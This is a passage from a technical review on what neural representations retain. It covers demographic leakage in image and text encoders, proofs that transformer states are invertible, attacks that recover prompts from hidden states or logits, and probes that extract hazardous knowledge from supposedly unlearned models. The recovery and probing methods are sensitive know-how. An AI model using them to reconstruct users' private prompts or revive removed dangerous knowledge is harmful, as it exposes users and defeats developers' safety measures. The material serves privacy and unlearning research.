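In Song and Shmatikov's Twitter experiment, a network learned to predict an author's age from a single tweet, but its last layer also helped an attacker identify which of 151 people had written the tweet. Some leakage was unavoidable because each author's age is fixed in such data. Training against an adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, so most of the leakage remained, while accuracy on age fell from 76.22% to 57.97%.

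Current text encoders also respond to explicit demographic words. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports a test of the CLIP text encoder inside Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator. The researchers added each of 24 descriptions of a patient's age, sex and race to 36,562 summaries of chest X-ray reports and measured how far the encoder's representation of each summary moved. Representations of the quarter of summaries with the fewest words moved 2.8 times as far as those of the quarter with the most. On a curve fitted to the results, doubling the length of a summary reduces the movement by about 37%.

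The encoder may retain the description even when the movement is smaller. If the word "female" always shifts the representation in the same direction, a probe could detect a very small shift. The size of the shift is more useful for predicting the generated image, because a demographic word in a long prompt may have too little influence on it.

### The case for and against blaming the objective

In theory, infomax explains why encoders keep sensitive attributes, because an encoder that maximises the information shared by two views must keep every feature that both views preserve. He and Zhang's contrastive encoders did reveal more about such attributes than their supervised ones. Encoders trained without diagnostic labels also keep a lot of non-diagnostic information. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested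 18 public image models, 17 of them trained without such labels. From the models' representations of chest X-rays, a linear classifier identified which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. The scanner corresponds to the wallpaper in the three-bit example.

However, He and Zhang changed more than the objective. Only the contrastive encoders had first trained on the 100,000 extra photographs from STL10. Those photographs could have taught them general visual features that a network starting from random weights could not learn from about 6,000 faces. A fair test would give both networks the same start and train the attacker on faces that neither encoder had seen.

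It is also unclear whether infomax matters more than the mere absence of labels. Both encoders trained by self-distillation, which does not use InfoNCE, revealed more from chest X-rays than BiomedCLIP, which uses a contrastive loss. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On two datasets, a random forest predicted sex with 70% and 78% balanced accuracy from an encoder trained with SimCLR, and with 86% and 89% from SAM-Med3D, a model for outlining structures in medical scans. These encoders also differ in their training data and architecture, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the objective. They do show that a large leak can occur without a contrastive loss, and that such a loss doesn't always produce the largest leak.

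A controlled comparison would train encoders on the same images from the same starting weights and change only the objective. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did this with five objectives on 121,135 chest X-rays. They measured how similarly the encoders arrange images instead of how well a probe predicts race, but their main result still bears on the earlier studies. For each X-ray, they found the ten images each encoder placed closest to it and counted how many two encoders shared. Two small encoders trained on diagnostic labels, differing only in their random seed, shared 6% of these images. With the other four objectives, encoders shared between 41% and 65%.

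Much of a representation evidently depends on chance rather than on the labels. A feature unrelated to the labels might therefore be easy to decode after one training run and hard to decode after the next, although nobody has tested this for race on these encoders. Until someone does, comparing one supervised network with one contrastive network provides only weak evidence about the effects of their objectives.

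In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared outcomes by race after controlled training. They trained encoders on X-rays with contrastive learning, with diagnostic labels, or by matching images to reports, and then added simple disease classifiers. Within a hospital, racial groups differed in how often healthy patients received a false alarm, whatever the training objective and even when the encoder had random weights. The choice of objective therefore does not explain these differences. They are little evidence that the encoders leak race, though, because classifiers can have unequal error rates even when an encoder does not reveal race especially well.

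The ranking of training objectives can also depend on the type of probe. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compared encoders of matching design on grading flaws in emeralds. Supervised and contrastive encoders did best with linear probes, but an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images became competitive with a nonlinear one. Similarly, an objective that seems to protect a sensitive feature best against a linear attacker may lose that advantage against a neural network.

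Labels can make the problem worse when they are correlated with the sensitive feature, as in case B. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) studied six foundation models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and found that all six encoded age and sex. In one small dataset, the patients with glaucoma were older than the healthy people. Removing age and sex from the representations lowered the AUC for glaucoma by up to 0.09. When Sharma compared only patients and healthy people of similar age, the loss was no longer detectable, which suggests that the classifiers had been using age as a shortcut.

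Sharma then trained the last layers of one of these models, RETFound, on the glaucoma labels. Its ability to detect glaucoma did not change, but among people with healthy eyes, its glaucoma score was associated with age nearly twice as strongly as before.

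## What language models keep of the text they read

Most of the encoders in those studies learned from images, but a language model learns from raw text by predicting missing or later words. Whether this training amounts to infomax, a bottleneck or neither depends on what the prediction loss rewards.

### Predicting words as an objective

*A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* shows that several methods of training on text raise a lower bound on the mutual information between two parts of a passage. In skip-gram, an early method for computing word vectors, the parts are a word and one of its neighbours. In BERT, they are a word and the sentence with that word masked. The same framework covers GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it. The training objective resembles InfoNCE, except that the candidates are usually the whole vocabulary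 instead of a random sample.

Let C be the text so far, W the next token (a word or piece of a word) and Z the internal state that the model computes from C. If the model's average log-loss is L, then

H(W) − L ≤ I(Z;W) ≤ I(C;W).

Training lowers the loss L, which raises the lower bound on I(Z;W), the information that the representation Z carries about the next token W. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, I(Z;W) can never exceed 17 bits, although the text so far, C, may contain thousands. Infomax would instead maximise I(C;Z), the information that Z carries about all of C.

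One of the paper's experiments illustrates the difference. It adds an objective modelled on Deep InfoMax, in which the encoder must match a sentence to a phrase taken from it. The researchers first mask the phrase in the sentence, because the task would otherwise be trivial. Infomax proper would reward the encoder for copying the phrase.

Like the information bottleneck, language modelling rewards a state Z for carrying information about later words, I(Z;W), but it doesn't penalise the information Z keeps about the context, I(C;Z). A state that copies the entire context scores as well as a minimal one if both predict equally well. The objective therefore doesn't determine whether the model keeps a sensitive feature S that has no bearing on later words. In practice, many sensitive features, such as a writer's dialect, profession or politics, change which words are likely to follow, so a state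 that predicts as well as possible must record at least some of that information.

Fedzechkina and colleagues give two more reasons not to expect a true bottleneck. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve information. A general-purpose model must also handle tasks nobody specified in advance, such as answering a follow-up question, so it is unclear which label Y the bottleneck should use.

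### Different prompts produce different states

The claim that BERT loses nothing about its input rested on an assumption that no two sentences produce the same vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version of that assumption for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from earlier ones. With probability 1, every possible prompt up to the model's maximum length produces a different state at the last token.

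A model with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, shows why. Suppose it turns a prompt of two numbers (a, b) into θ₁a + θ₂b. The prompts (1, 2) and (2, 1) produce the same output only if θ₁ = θ₂. That condition is a line in the plane of possible weights, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing on it.

The proof for a transformer has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
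2. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts. If they first differ at an early token, for example, one attention head can copy information about that token to the last position. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the weights that make any two of them collide still have no volume, and random initial weights almost surely avoid them.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into a set without any. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is therefore still zero.

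Since the mapping from the prompt X to the representation Z has an inverse, I(Z;S) = I(X;S) for every feature S of the prompt, as under unconstrained infomax. This equality also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it is not evidence that training follows infomax. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other sufficiently smooth training rules, so it should apply to a transformer trained with a smooth penalty on S. Such a penalty could make S harder to read from Z, but it could not lower I(Z;S) without noise or rounding.

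The theorem does not hold if two tokens have exactly the same input vector, because swapping them changes nothing. The proofs also assume smooth activation functions and exact real numbers, but computers round numbers.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the final states of all 5 billion pairs. No pair came within 10⁻⁶, the threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. They then extended each of the ten prompts with the closest states by adding each token in the vocabulary in turn. For a small Gemma 3 model from Google, they found no collisions among more than 343 billion resulting pairs. These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible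 prompts, but they show that ordinary rounding does not readily cause collisions.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the states at one layer. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and does the same for the second. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a prompt of 20 tokens takes at most a million tries, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

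SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly on GPT-2 Small, including some made of random tokens. It used gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SIPIT was equally accurate on larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 10-token prompts in about nine minutes each, after trying only 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

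A second study suggests that recovery doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) start with a continuous vector in place of the missing token and adjust it until the model's predicted state matches the observed one. They then test the real tokens nearest to that vector. With GPT-2 Small and 10-token web extracts, their standard settings recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and their most thorough settings recovered 97.5%. They attribute the gain to testing more candidates, but the thorough settings also allowed twice as many search steps. In another of their tests, doubling the steps without adding candidates recovered about 84%, so both changes probably helped.

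SIPIT is still the better attack. On 100 of the same prompts, it was right every time and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with about 30 seconds for the thorough version of the newer method. With the newer method, an attacker can tell whether the recovery worked without seeing the original text. Correctly recovered tokens reproduce the observed states almost perfectly, while a wrong token causes an error about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt.

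The errors fell mostly on common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors for these tokens lie close together, whereas names, technical terms and digits are easier to separate. They report the number of failures for each token, not its failure rate, so some of the pattern may reflect how often common words occur. If their explanation is right, the words most likely to be sensitive are also the easiest to recover, and a prompt recovered with "a" in place of "the" can still reveal a diagnosis.

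Both attacks require the model's weights and the state at every position. An attacker might obtain those states if a phone ran part of the model and sent them to a server, or if a company stored them for reuse. The theorem implies that the last state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work. The gradient study covers only one small model and short English texts, and tests no defences.

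### Compression during pretraining

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that language models learn by discarding information. They use a method called the **soft-entropy estimator**, which works as follows for each layer:

1. Scale every token's state to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with 100 random reference directions and convert the similarities into 100 shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer directions.
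3. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result. This is the estimate of H(Z).
4. Do the same for all tokens with the same label x to estimate H(Z|x), and subtract the average of these from H(Z).

They divide the result by log 100 so that it lies between 0 and 1, then average it over layers. For I(X;Z), the label is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it. For I(Z;Y), the label is the same number of following tokens. They call a model optimally compressed when the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) reaches 1.

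The main experiments use OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the model's information about the current token and the next token rose at first. Then, as the prediction loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next one stayed roughly constant. With labels of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell, but the ratio came closer to 1. The pattern also appeared on two other sets of text and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

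The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar course. The 1-billion version also expanded, but its ratio then fluctuated and slowly moved away from 1. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model must be large enough to compress a given amount of data. Results from Pythia, another model family, support the view that the amount of data also matters. Pythia's developers trained every version on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia compressed, while the 6.9-billion version was still expanding late in training.

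At the end of training, models from several developers had similar ratios, close to 1. Among 47 models, the ratio correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (rank correlation 0.52). This shows that the measure captures something useful, but not that these models have discarded everything irrelevant. The data processing inequality keeps the ratio from exceeding 1 only if X includes everything the state depends on. Here X is at most four tokens, but the state can depend on hundreds. A state that recorded only an earlier word could carry information about the next token and none about the current one, so its ratio would exceed 1.

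Compression also doesn't necessarily replace wording with meaning. In finished models, states in the middle layers have low entropy, which some researchers had taken as a sign of good representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers and finds that exact wording has the most influence near those middle layers, where performance on meaning is weak. If a writer's dialect shows in word choice, a compressed layer may still reveal it.

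### Why the two results are compatible

The soft-entropy estimate is a lower bound on the information in a state, apart from sampling error. Imagine drawing one of the 100 reference directions at random, with the state's shares as the probabilities, and calling the result T. The estimator measures I(X;T) for each layer. Because T depends only on the state,

I(X;T) ≤ I(X;Z).

The lower bound can therefore fall during training while I(X;Z) stays the same.

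T can carry much less information than the exact state. It has only 100 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits about anything. The highest estimate of its information about the current token in the finished models was 15% of this maximum, or about 1 bit. But the exact state at that position identifies the current token and everything before it, according to the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues.

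A lower estimate may reflect tighter clustering instead of lost information, as in the dispute about compression in small networks. If the sign of one coordinate records S and training shrinks that coordinate to a thousandth of its size, the estimated information about S falls nearly to zero, but a probe that reads the sign still identifies S every time.

Nikolaou and colleagues consider the whole prompt, while Conklin and colleagues measure information about a few neighbouring tokens. As a model learns to use context, its states for the word "the" may differ more from one text to another. This raises H(Z|x), the entropy of the states for a given token, and so can lower the estimated information about the token, even though the state reflects more of the surrounding text. Some of the measured compression could therefore come from better use of context, including clues to who wrote the text.

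The injectivity theorem implies that the exact state contains everything the prompt reveals about a sensitive feature such as the writer's dialect. The compression results don't show whether dialect becomes easier or harder to read, because the researchers didn't measure it. They did measure one property that isn't a token, whether human raters had preferred a response over an alternative. Models with more information about this property did better on the benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.76. In the Llama family, later training increased that information while overall compression changed little. So a model can compress information about individual tokens and still represent a broad property of the text well.

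### Rounding and limited readers

Rounding could make the theorem fail by giving two prompts the same stored state. Von Strauss proves that if m is the smallest distance between any two states in a set, all the states remain distinct as long as error moves each one by less than m/2. An error of m/2 or more could move the closest two to the same point.

For a state with 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, rounding each number to the nearest multiple of δ moves the state by at most 32δ, so collisions are impossible if δ is below m/64. With 8 bits per number, this holds if the largest number in any state is below about 2m. With 4 bits, the largest number must be below about m/8, and in the deeper layers it isn't. Von Strauss rounded the stored states of the instruction-tuned version of this model. Among the test prompts, 8 bits caused no collisions, but 4 bits caused 1,713 pairs to collide, mostly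 in the deeper layers. A less crude rounding method would probably cause fewer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the model's weights, rather than its states, to 4 bits.

Some very long prompts must produce the same state at the last token. A state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once they are longer than about 3,900 tokens. However, most of those prompts would be gibberish, and the states at earlier positions would still help to tell them apart.

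When two prompts share a state, the collision hides S only if the prompts have different values of S. Two versions of a medical note that differ in one comma could share a state that still reveals the diagnosis. Rounding or added noise may therefore prevent exact reconstruction of a text long before it hides the text's subject, language or dialect.

A reader who cannot see the internal states may learn much less. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this in their experiment with yes-or-no questions about pictures by training linear probes on both the model's outputs and its internal states. Before answering, the model assigns a score, called a **logit**, to every possible next token. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. Colour and size refer to the object in the question, and the last column gives the average error in counting the other objects.

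| What the probe reads | Colour (%) | Size (%) | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Best internal layer | 85 | 89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14 | 56 | 1.78 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 84 | 73 | 1.51 |
| Top 20 logits for each answer | 48 | 67 | 1.55 |

The top two logits usually correspond to "yes" and "no" and reveal little about the object. A few dozen logits reveal its colour almost as well as the internal states do, and probes can also detect attributes that the question didn't mention. The last row simulates a commercial service that shows users only 20 logits for each answer. In that setting, the probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and their accuracy levelled off at about 5,000 queries.

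A reader may also lack a good enough method for recovering the information in a text. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a model a hidden instruction to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They prove that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, the numbers are enough to identify the instruction, because no other instruction predicts them as well. Seven existing search methods, run 20 times each, never named the animal. Their own method, which found input vectors that predicted the numbers well and then had the model put those vectors into words, named it in 18 of 20 runs on the same data.

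## Hazardous knowledge after unlearning and data filtering

Infomax concerns I(X;Z), the information a network's activations Z carry about its current input X. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen comes from training text and is stored in the model's weights, where it remains whatever the current input is. A network could therefore maximise I(X;Z) without containing any hazardous knowledge, or discard most of every prompt and still contain knowledge its developer wants removed.

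The two kinds of information meet when a prompt asks about a stored fact. Suppose a benchmark's designers invent a novelist and draw her birth year at random from 64 possibilities, so that the year A has an entropy of 6 bits. A question Q about the year contains no information about the answer. If the model learned the year in training, its weights θ add the answer to the activations Z as it processes the question. The training data D can affect Z only through the weights, so by the data processing inequality

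I(Z;A|Q) ≤ I(θ;A) ≤ I(D;A).

For a model that always gives the right year, all three are 6 bits. If the training data contain no information about the year, all three are zero, and no probe can do better than guessing.

These quantities describe what would happen across many possible birth years, but an auditor has one trained model and one set of facts. Computing mutual information across questions doesn't help, because each question has one right answer. Any state that identifies the question therefore determines the answer, and by the injectivity theorem for transformers, even a network with random weights has such states. A useful audit instead tests whether a probe can answer questions outside its training set, since the probe could have learned the answers to its training questions itself.

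A developer can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights after training (unlearning) or keep it out of the training data (data filtering).

### Hidden states and outputs after unlearning

In its final step, a language model multiplies the state Z by a matrix to get a logit for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving Z along some direction v changes all the logits by nearly the same amount, the output hardly depends on where Z lies along v.

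Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, analyse a sensitive feature S stored along such a direction. They call v ε-insensitive if, for each unit moved, no logit's change differs from a common value by more than ε. Let μ be the average position along v for a given value of S, with Gaussian noise of variance τ² around it. If C is the text so far and W is the next token, then, in nats,

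I(Z;S) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

I(W;S|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ).

If μ is Gaussian, its entropy power N(μ) equals its variance. If that variance is 9 and the noise variance is 1, the state carries at least 1.66 bits about S, as much as the infomax unit that read a sensitive component of that strength. If ε is 0.01, the next token carries at most 0.0013 bits about S given the text so far. An unlearning method could therefore hide S from the output by changing only the last layer.

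The theorem applies only loosely to real models. It assumes noise that is independent of the text, but an ordinary transformer's state is a fixed function of its text. The lower bound is also zero when S has finitely many values, such as a choice between four answers, because the entropy power of such a variable is zero. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves a simpler result for classifiers that requires neither independent noise nor a continuous S. Suppose the output matrix maps some nonzero vector z₀ to zero. A network could then add z₀ to its state for every forgotten image without changing any output, and a linear probe could still detect the shift.

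Both results show what is possible, not what unlearning methods do in practice. Experiments on image classifiers show that a method can pass output tests while changing little of the model. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) froze a classifier's encoder and retrained only its last layer to imitate the original model with one class removed. This took 6.2 seconds, while the established methods they compared it with took about 30 to 60 times as long. It scored better than all of them on a membership inference test, even though it left every activation before the last layer unchanged.

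Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that established methods often do something similar. In a well-trained classifier, the states for each class cluster around an average, and the output layer's weights for that class point towards it. After unlearning, the clusters largely remained, but the weights for the forgotten class had turned away from its cluster. For one method, NegGrad+, updating only the last layer gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 93.08% on the others, compared with 0% and 92.85% when updating the whole network.

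### Probing language models for forgotten answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested language models on three benchmarks. TOFU has questions about invented authors, MUSE uses news articles, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. For each layer of each model, they trained a new output layer to generate the supposedly forgotten answers from that layer's states. They trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest.

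In one MUSE example, the right answer was 2005. Models altered by three unlearning methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a probe on a late layer of each model produced 2005. After unlearning with three of the five existing methods tested on MUSE, models reproduced almost none of the news text word for word, yet probes recovered significant amounts of it from several layers. On TOFU, models altered by nearly every method leaked more information from their hidden states than from their output.

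The WMDP results also cast doubt on multiple-choice accuracy as a measure of unlearning. RMU, which pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original values, had looked best on this measure, lowering accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods. Linear probes had also recovered little, but the generative probes recovered much more. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that unlearning can make a model fail every multiple-choice question by disturbing its ranking of a few answer tokens, while its states still allow a probe to generate the answer as free text.

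However, some of what the probes recovered may have come from their own training data. Each probe is as large as the model's output layer, and the TOFU forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors. If the researchers divided the questions at random between training and testing, the probes would have trained on other questions about the same authors. The researchers also didn't run the probes on a model that had never learned the material, so it is unclear how much the probes would have recovered from such a model.

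Goel and colleagues did include such a model. They measured information about F, which records whether a text belongs to the forget set, the data the developer wants removed. If B is the original model's representation of the text, then

I(F;B) = unlearned information + residual information.

The residual part is the information that the unlearned model's representation shares with B, and the unlearned part is the information found only in B. Goel and colleagues estimate the residual part by training one logistic regression on each model's last layer, with a penalty for disagreement between the two. They then subtract the average log-loss of the two regressions from H(F), as with any probe.

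The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a model retrained without the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
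| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

SimNPO and RMU look almost equal when judged by their outputs, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual information. The five methods ranked in the same order on two other models. Residual information also predicted how well two known attacks would reverse the unlearning, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71. A standard membership inference score was a worse predictor in every comparison.

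The exact numbers of bits are less reliable. The two parts should add up to I(F;B), which is the same for every method because they all start from the same model. But the sum is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so the estimates are better for ranking methods than for certifying a specific number of bits.

RMU does best in this audit but did badly against the generative probes on WMDP. Goel and colleagues measure whether a linear classifier can tell which texts the developer wanted removed, while the generative probes measure whether the content of those texts can be recovered. A model could do well on the first test and still fail the second, which matters more when the knowledge is dangerous.

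Goel and colleagues also use their two classifiers to make a model refuse questions that both classifiers confidently link to the forget set. With RMU, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But the score requires the original model's activations for every question, so the developer would have to keep running that model, which still has the knowledge.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

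A probe that recognises a forgotten class may be using general features that the network would have learned anyway, so the right comparison is a network retrained without the class. Two studies made this comparison by removing one class from CIFAR-10 and training a linear probe on labelled images of all ten classes. The table gives accuracy on the removed class, in percent.

| Model | Output, Yong and colleagues | Probe, Yong and colleagues | Output, Gao and colleagues | Probe, Gao and colleagues |
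|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.20 | 93.98 | 94.02 |
| Retrained | 0 | 45.14 | 0 | 77.35 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 46.02 | 0 | 74.79 |
| SSD | 0 | 70.24 | – | – |
| Random labels | – | – | 0 | 92.49 |

SCRUB trains the network to differ from the original model's outputs on forgotten images and match them on the rest. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forgotten images. Both methods give 0% accuracy at the output, but only SCRUB comes close to retraining under the probe.

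The two retrained baselines differ by 32 percentage points, probably because the groups trained their networks and probes differently. SSD's 70.24% is a clear failure because it is far above the 45.14% baseline, but it would have looked like a success against 77.35%. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a retrained model from the same experiment. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues found that the probe was more accurate on the removed class in the retrained network (85.20%) than in the original one (75.00%).

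The baseline was much lower for the invented authors in TOFU, with only 0.002 or 0.003 bits of residual information in the retrained models. This is probably because a network that has learned to recognise ships and birds has features that help to identify an aeroplane, whereas other authors' biographies don't reveal which invented authors belong to the forget set.

Jeon and colleagues build the retrained model into their measure. They estimate the information about F in each layer of the unlearned, original and retrained networks, then compute

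IDI = Σ [I(Z_unlearned;F) − I(Z_retrained;F)] / Σ [I(Z_original;F) − I(Z_retrained;F)],

adding up over layers. A value of 1 means that the network kept as much as the original, and 0 means that it matches retraining in total, although an excess in one layer could cancel a deficit in another. The network with only a new last layer scores exactly 1, since its encoder is the original's.

SCRUB scored −0.056 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, in line with the two probe studies. But when Jeon and colleagues removed five classes from ImageNet, SCRUB scored 0.517. When Gao and colleagues removed 20 classes from a smaller version of ImageNet, their probe reached 56.90% accuracy after SCRUB and 30.36% after retraining. A method that matches retraining on CIFAR-10 may therefore fall well short on a harder dataset.

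Even on CIFAR-10, SCRUB differs from retraining in other ways. Yong and colleagues trained ten networks without the removed class, to see how much retrained networks vary, and compared how each network arranges images of that class. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, pairs of retrained networks averaged 0.800. The SCRUB network scored 0.517 against the retrained networks, lower than the original network's 0.580. This doesn't prove that SCRUB kept information about the class, because unlearning can also distort a representation in unrelated ways.

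They then showed each network five images of the removed class again and counted the passes it needed to recognise 90% of new ones. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes. SSD took 25 to 35 passes in all three runs. SCRUB needed only 4 or 5, but its accuracy on every other class fell to zero, so it was presumably labelling every image an aeroplane. Networks treated with a method called Amnesiac never recovered, although a probe could read the class from them with 74.68% accuracy, so being easy to probe evidently doesn't make a network easy to retrain.

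### Imitating a model that never memorised

Retraining a language model is expensive, so a developer might train the existing one to imitate a small model that never saw the hazardous text. Rupa and Andy (2026) tested this in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* on small transformers with nine injected secrets. After imitation, the probability of reciting a secret was about 0.00003, and performance on other text had barely changed. But matching the outputs of the model that had never memorised the secrets did not reproduce its internal states. A probe for memorised text still had an accuracy of 0.922 after imitation, compared with 0.661 on that model's best layer.

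Their probe learns from several memorised passages and their paraphrases, then classifies a passage it has never seen, so it can't rely on the words of one passage. This doesn't fully isolate memorisation, however. They subtract the accuracy of a probe that separates two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model has memorised. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the remaining gap averaged 0.323. In the same network with random weights, which had memorised nothing, it was 0.188. More than half of the gap may therefore come from differences between the texts themselves.

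They also found that, after they applied their own unlearning method, a new probe on the last layer misclassified every held-out passage. An auditor might take this 0% accuracy as proof of erasure, but an attacker could reverse the probe's answers, as with the adversaries used to train image encoders.

### Unlearning objectives that target the representation

If output-based methods leave the representation intact, a natural remedy is to penalise what the representation contains. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, do this with a version of the information bottleneck. They leave the model's weights alone and add a small function f that changes the last layer's state from z to z′ = f(z). It has two aims:

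- for retained data, z′ should stay as close as possible to z;
- for forgotten data, z′ should carry no information about the input.

The first becomes a penalty on the squared distance between z and f(z). For the second, the researchers derive an upper bound on I(Z′;X_f), where X_f is a forgotten input. Minimising this bound means minimising the average squared distance between f(z) for a forgotten input and the states of examples drawn from the whole dataset. The mean of those states minimises this distance, so the ideal f sends every forgotten input to the mean state of the whole dataset.

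Once all the forgotten inputs share one state, nobody can use z′ to tell them apart. But someone could still tell that an input belongs to the forget set, because retained inputs stay where they were. The collapse must also be complete to protect the information, because an attacker can magnify any differences that f only shrinks. Anyone with access to the model's internals can still read z before f changes it, since the original weights remain.

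Almudévar and Ortega report that their method gives more reliable forgetting and better performance on retained data than methods that change the weights. It also has a version for developers who no longer have the retained data. This version replaces each class's states with the output layer's weights for that class, which works if the two point in the same direction, as Gao and colleagues found for networks before unlearning.

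Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, use one objective to remove either a feature or a set of training examples. The objective balances usefulness for the task against the information that the released output reveals about an unwanted variable. To remove a feature, that variable is S, as in the objectives that exclude a named feature. To remove training data, the variable marks whether an example comes from the retained data alone or from a mix of retained and forgotten data. The penalty therefore covers only what the forgotten data adds. If a retained textbook contains the same hazardous fact as a forgotten paper, the objective does not penalize the model for keeping that fact.

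Whether such objectives remove more than ordinary unlearning depends on the method. Jeon and colleagues' COLA first squeezes each retained class into a tight cluster, so that forgotten images fall into the other classes' clusters. Its IDI was 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.040 on ImageNet, the closest to retraining of the 12 methods tested on each. But Yong and colleagues could still read the removed class with 83.38% accuracy after applying POUR-P, which edits the last layer's states directly. This was the highest accuracy among the seven methods they compared.

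Gao and colleagues constrained the output layer's weights for each class to equal the average state of that class. An unlearning method then has to change the states, because it can no longer succeed by turning the weights away. Combined with the UNSIR method, the constraint lowered the probe's accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class to 31.16%, far below the retrained network's 77.35%, though accuracy at the output was 12.91% instead of almost zero. Combined with random labels, the constraint mostly failed, with accuracy of 80.70% at the output and 85.71% under the probe.

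For language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains the model against its own probes:

1. Train probes on several layers to predict the forget-set text.
2. Change the model's weights to make the probes' predictions worse, while a standard unlearning loss suppresses the text at the output and another loss preserves performance on retained data.
3. Repeat both steps.

The table compares it with two existing methods on MUSE. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, in which someone trains the model further on a small part of the forgotten text. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the true text or answer.

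| | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten text, word for word | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| The same after relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Answers about forgotten text | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| The same after relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Answers about retained text | 55.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

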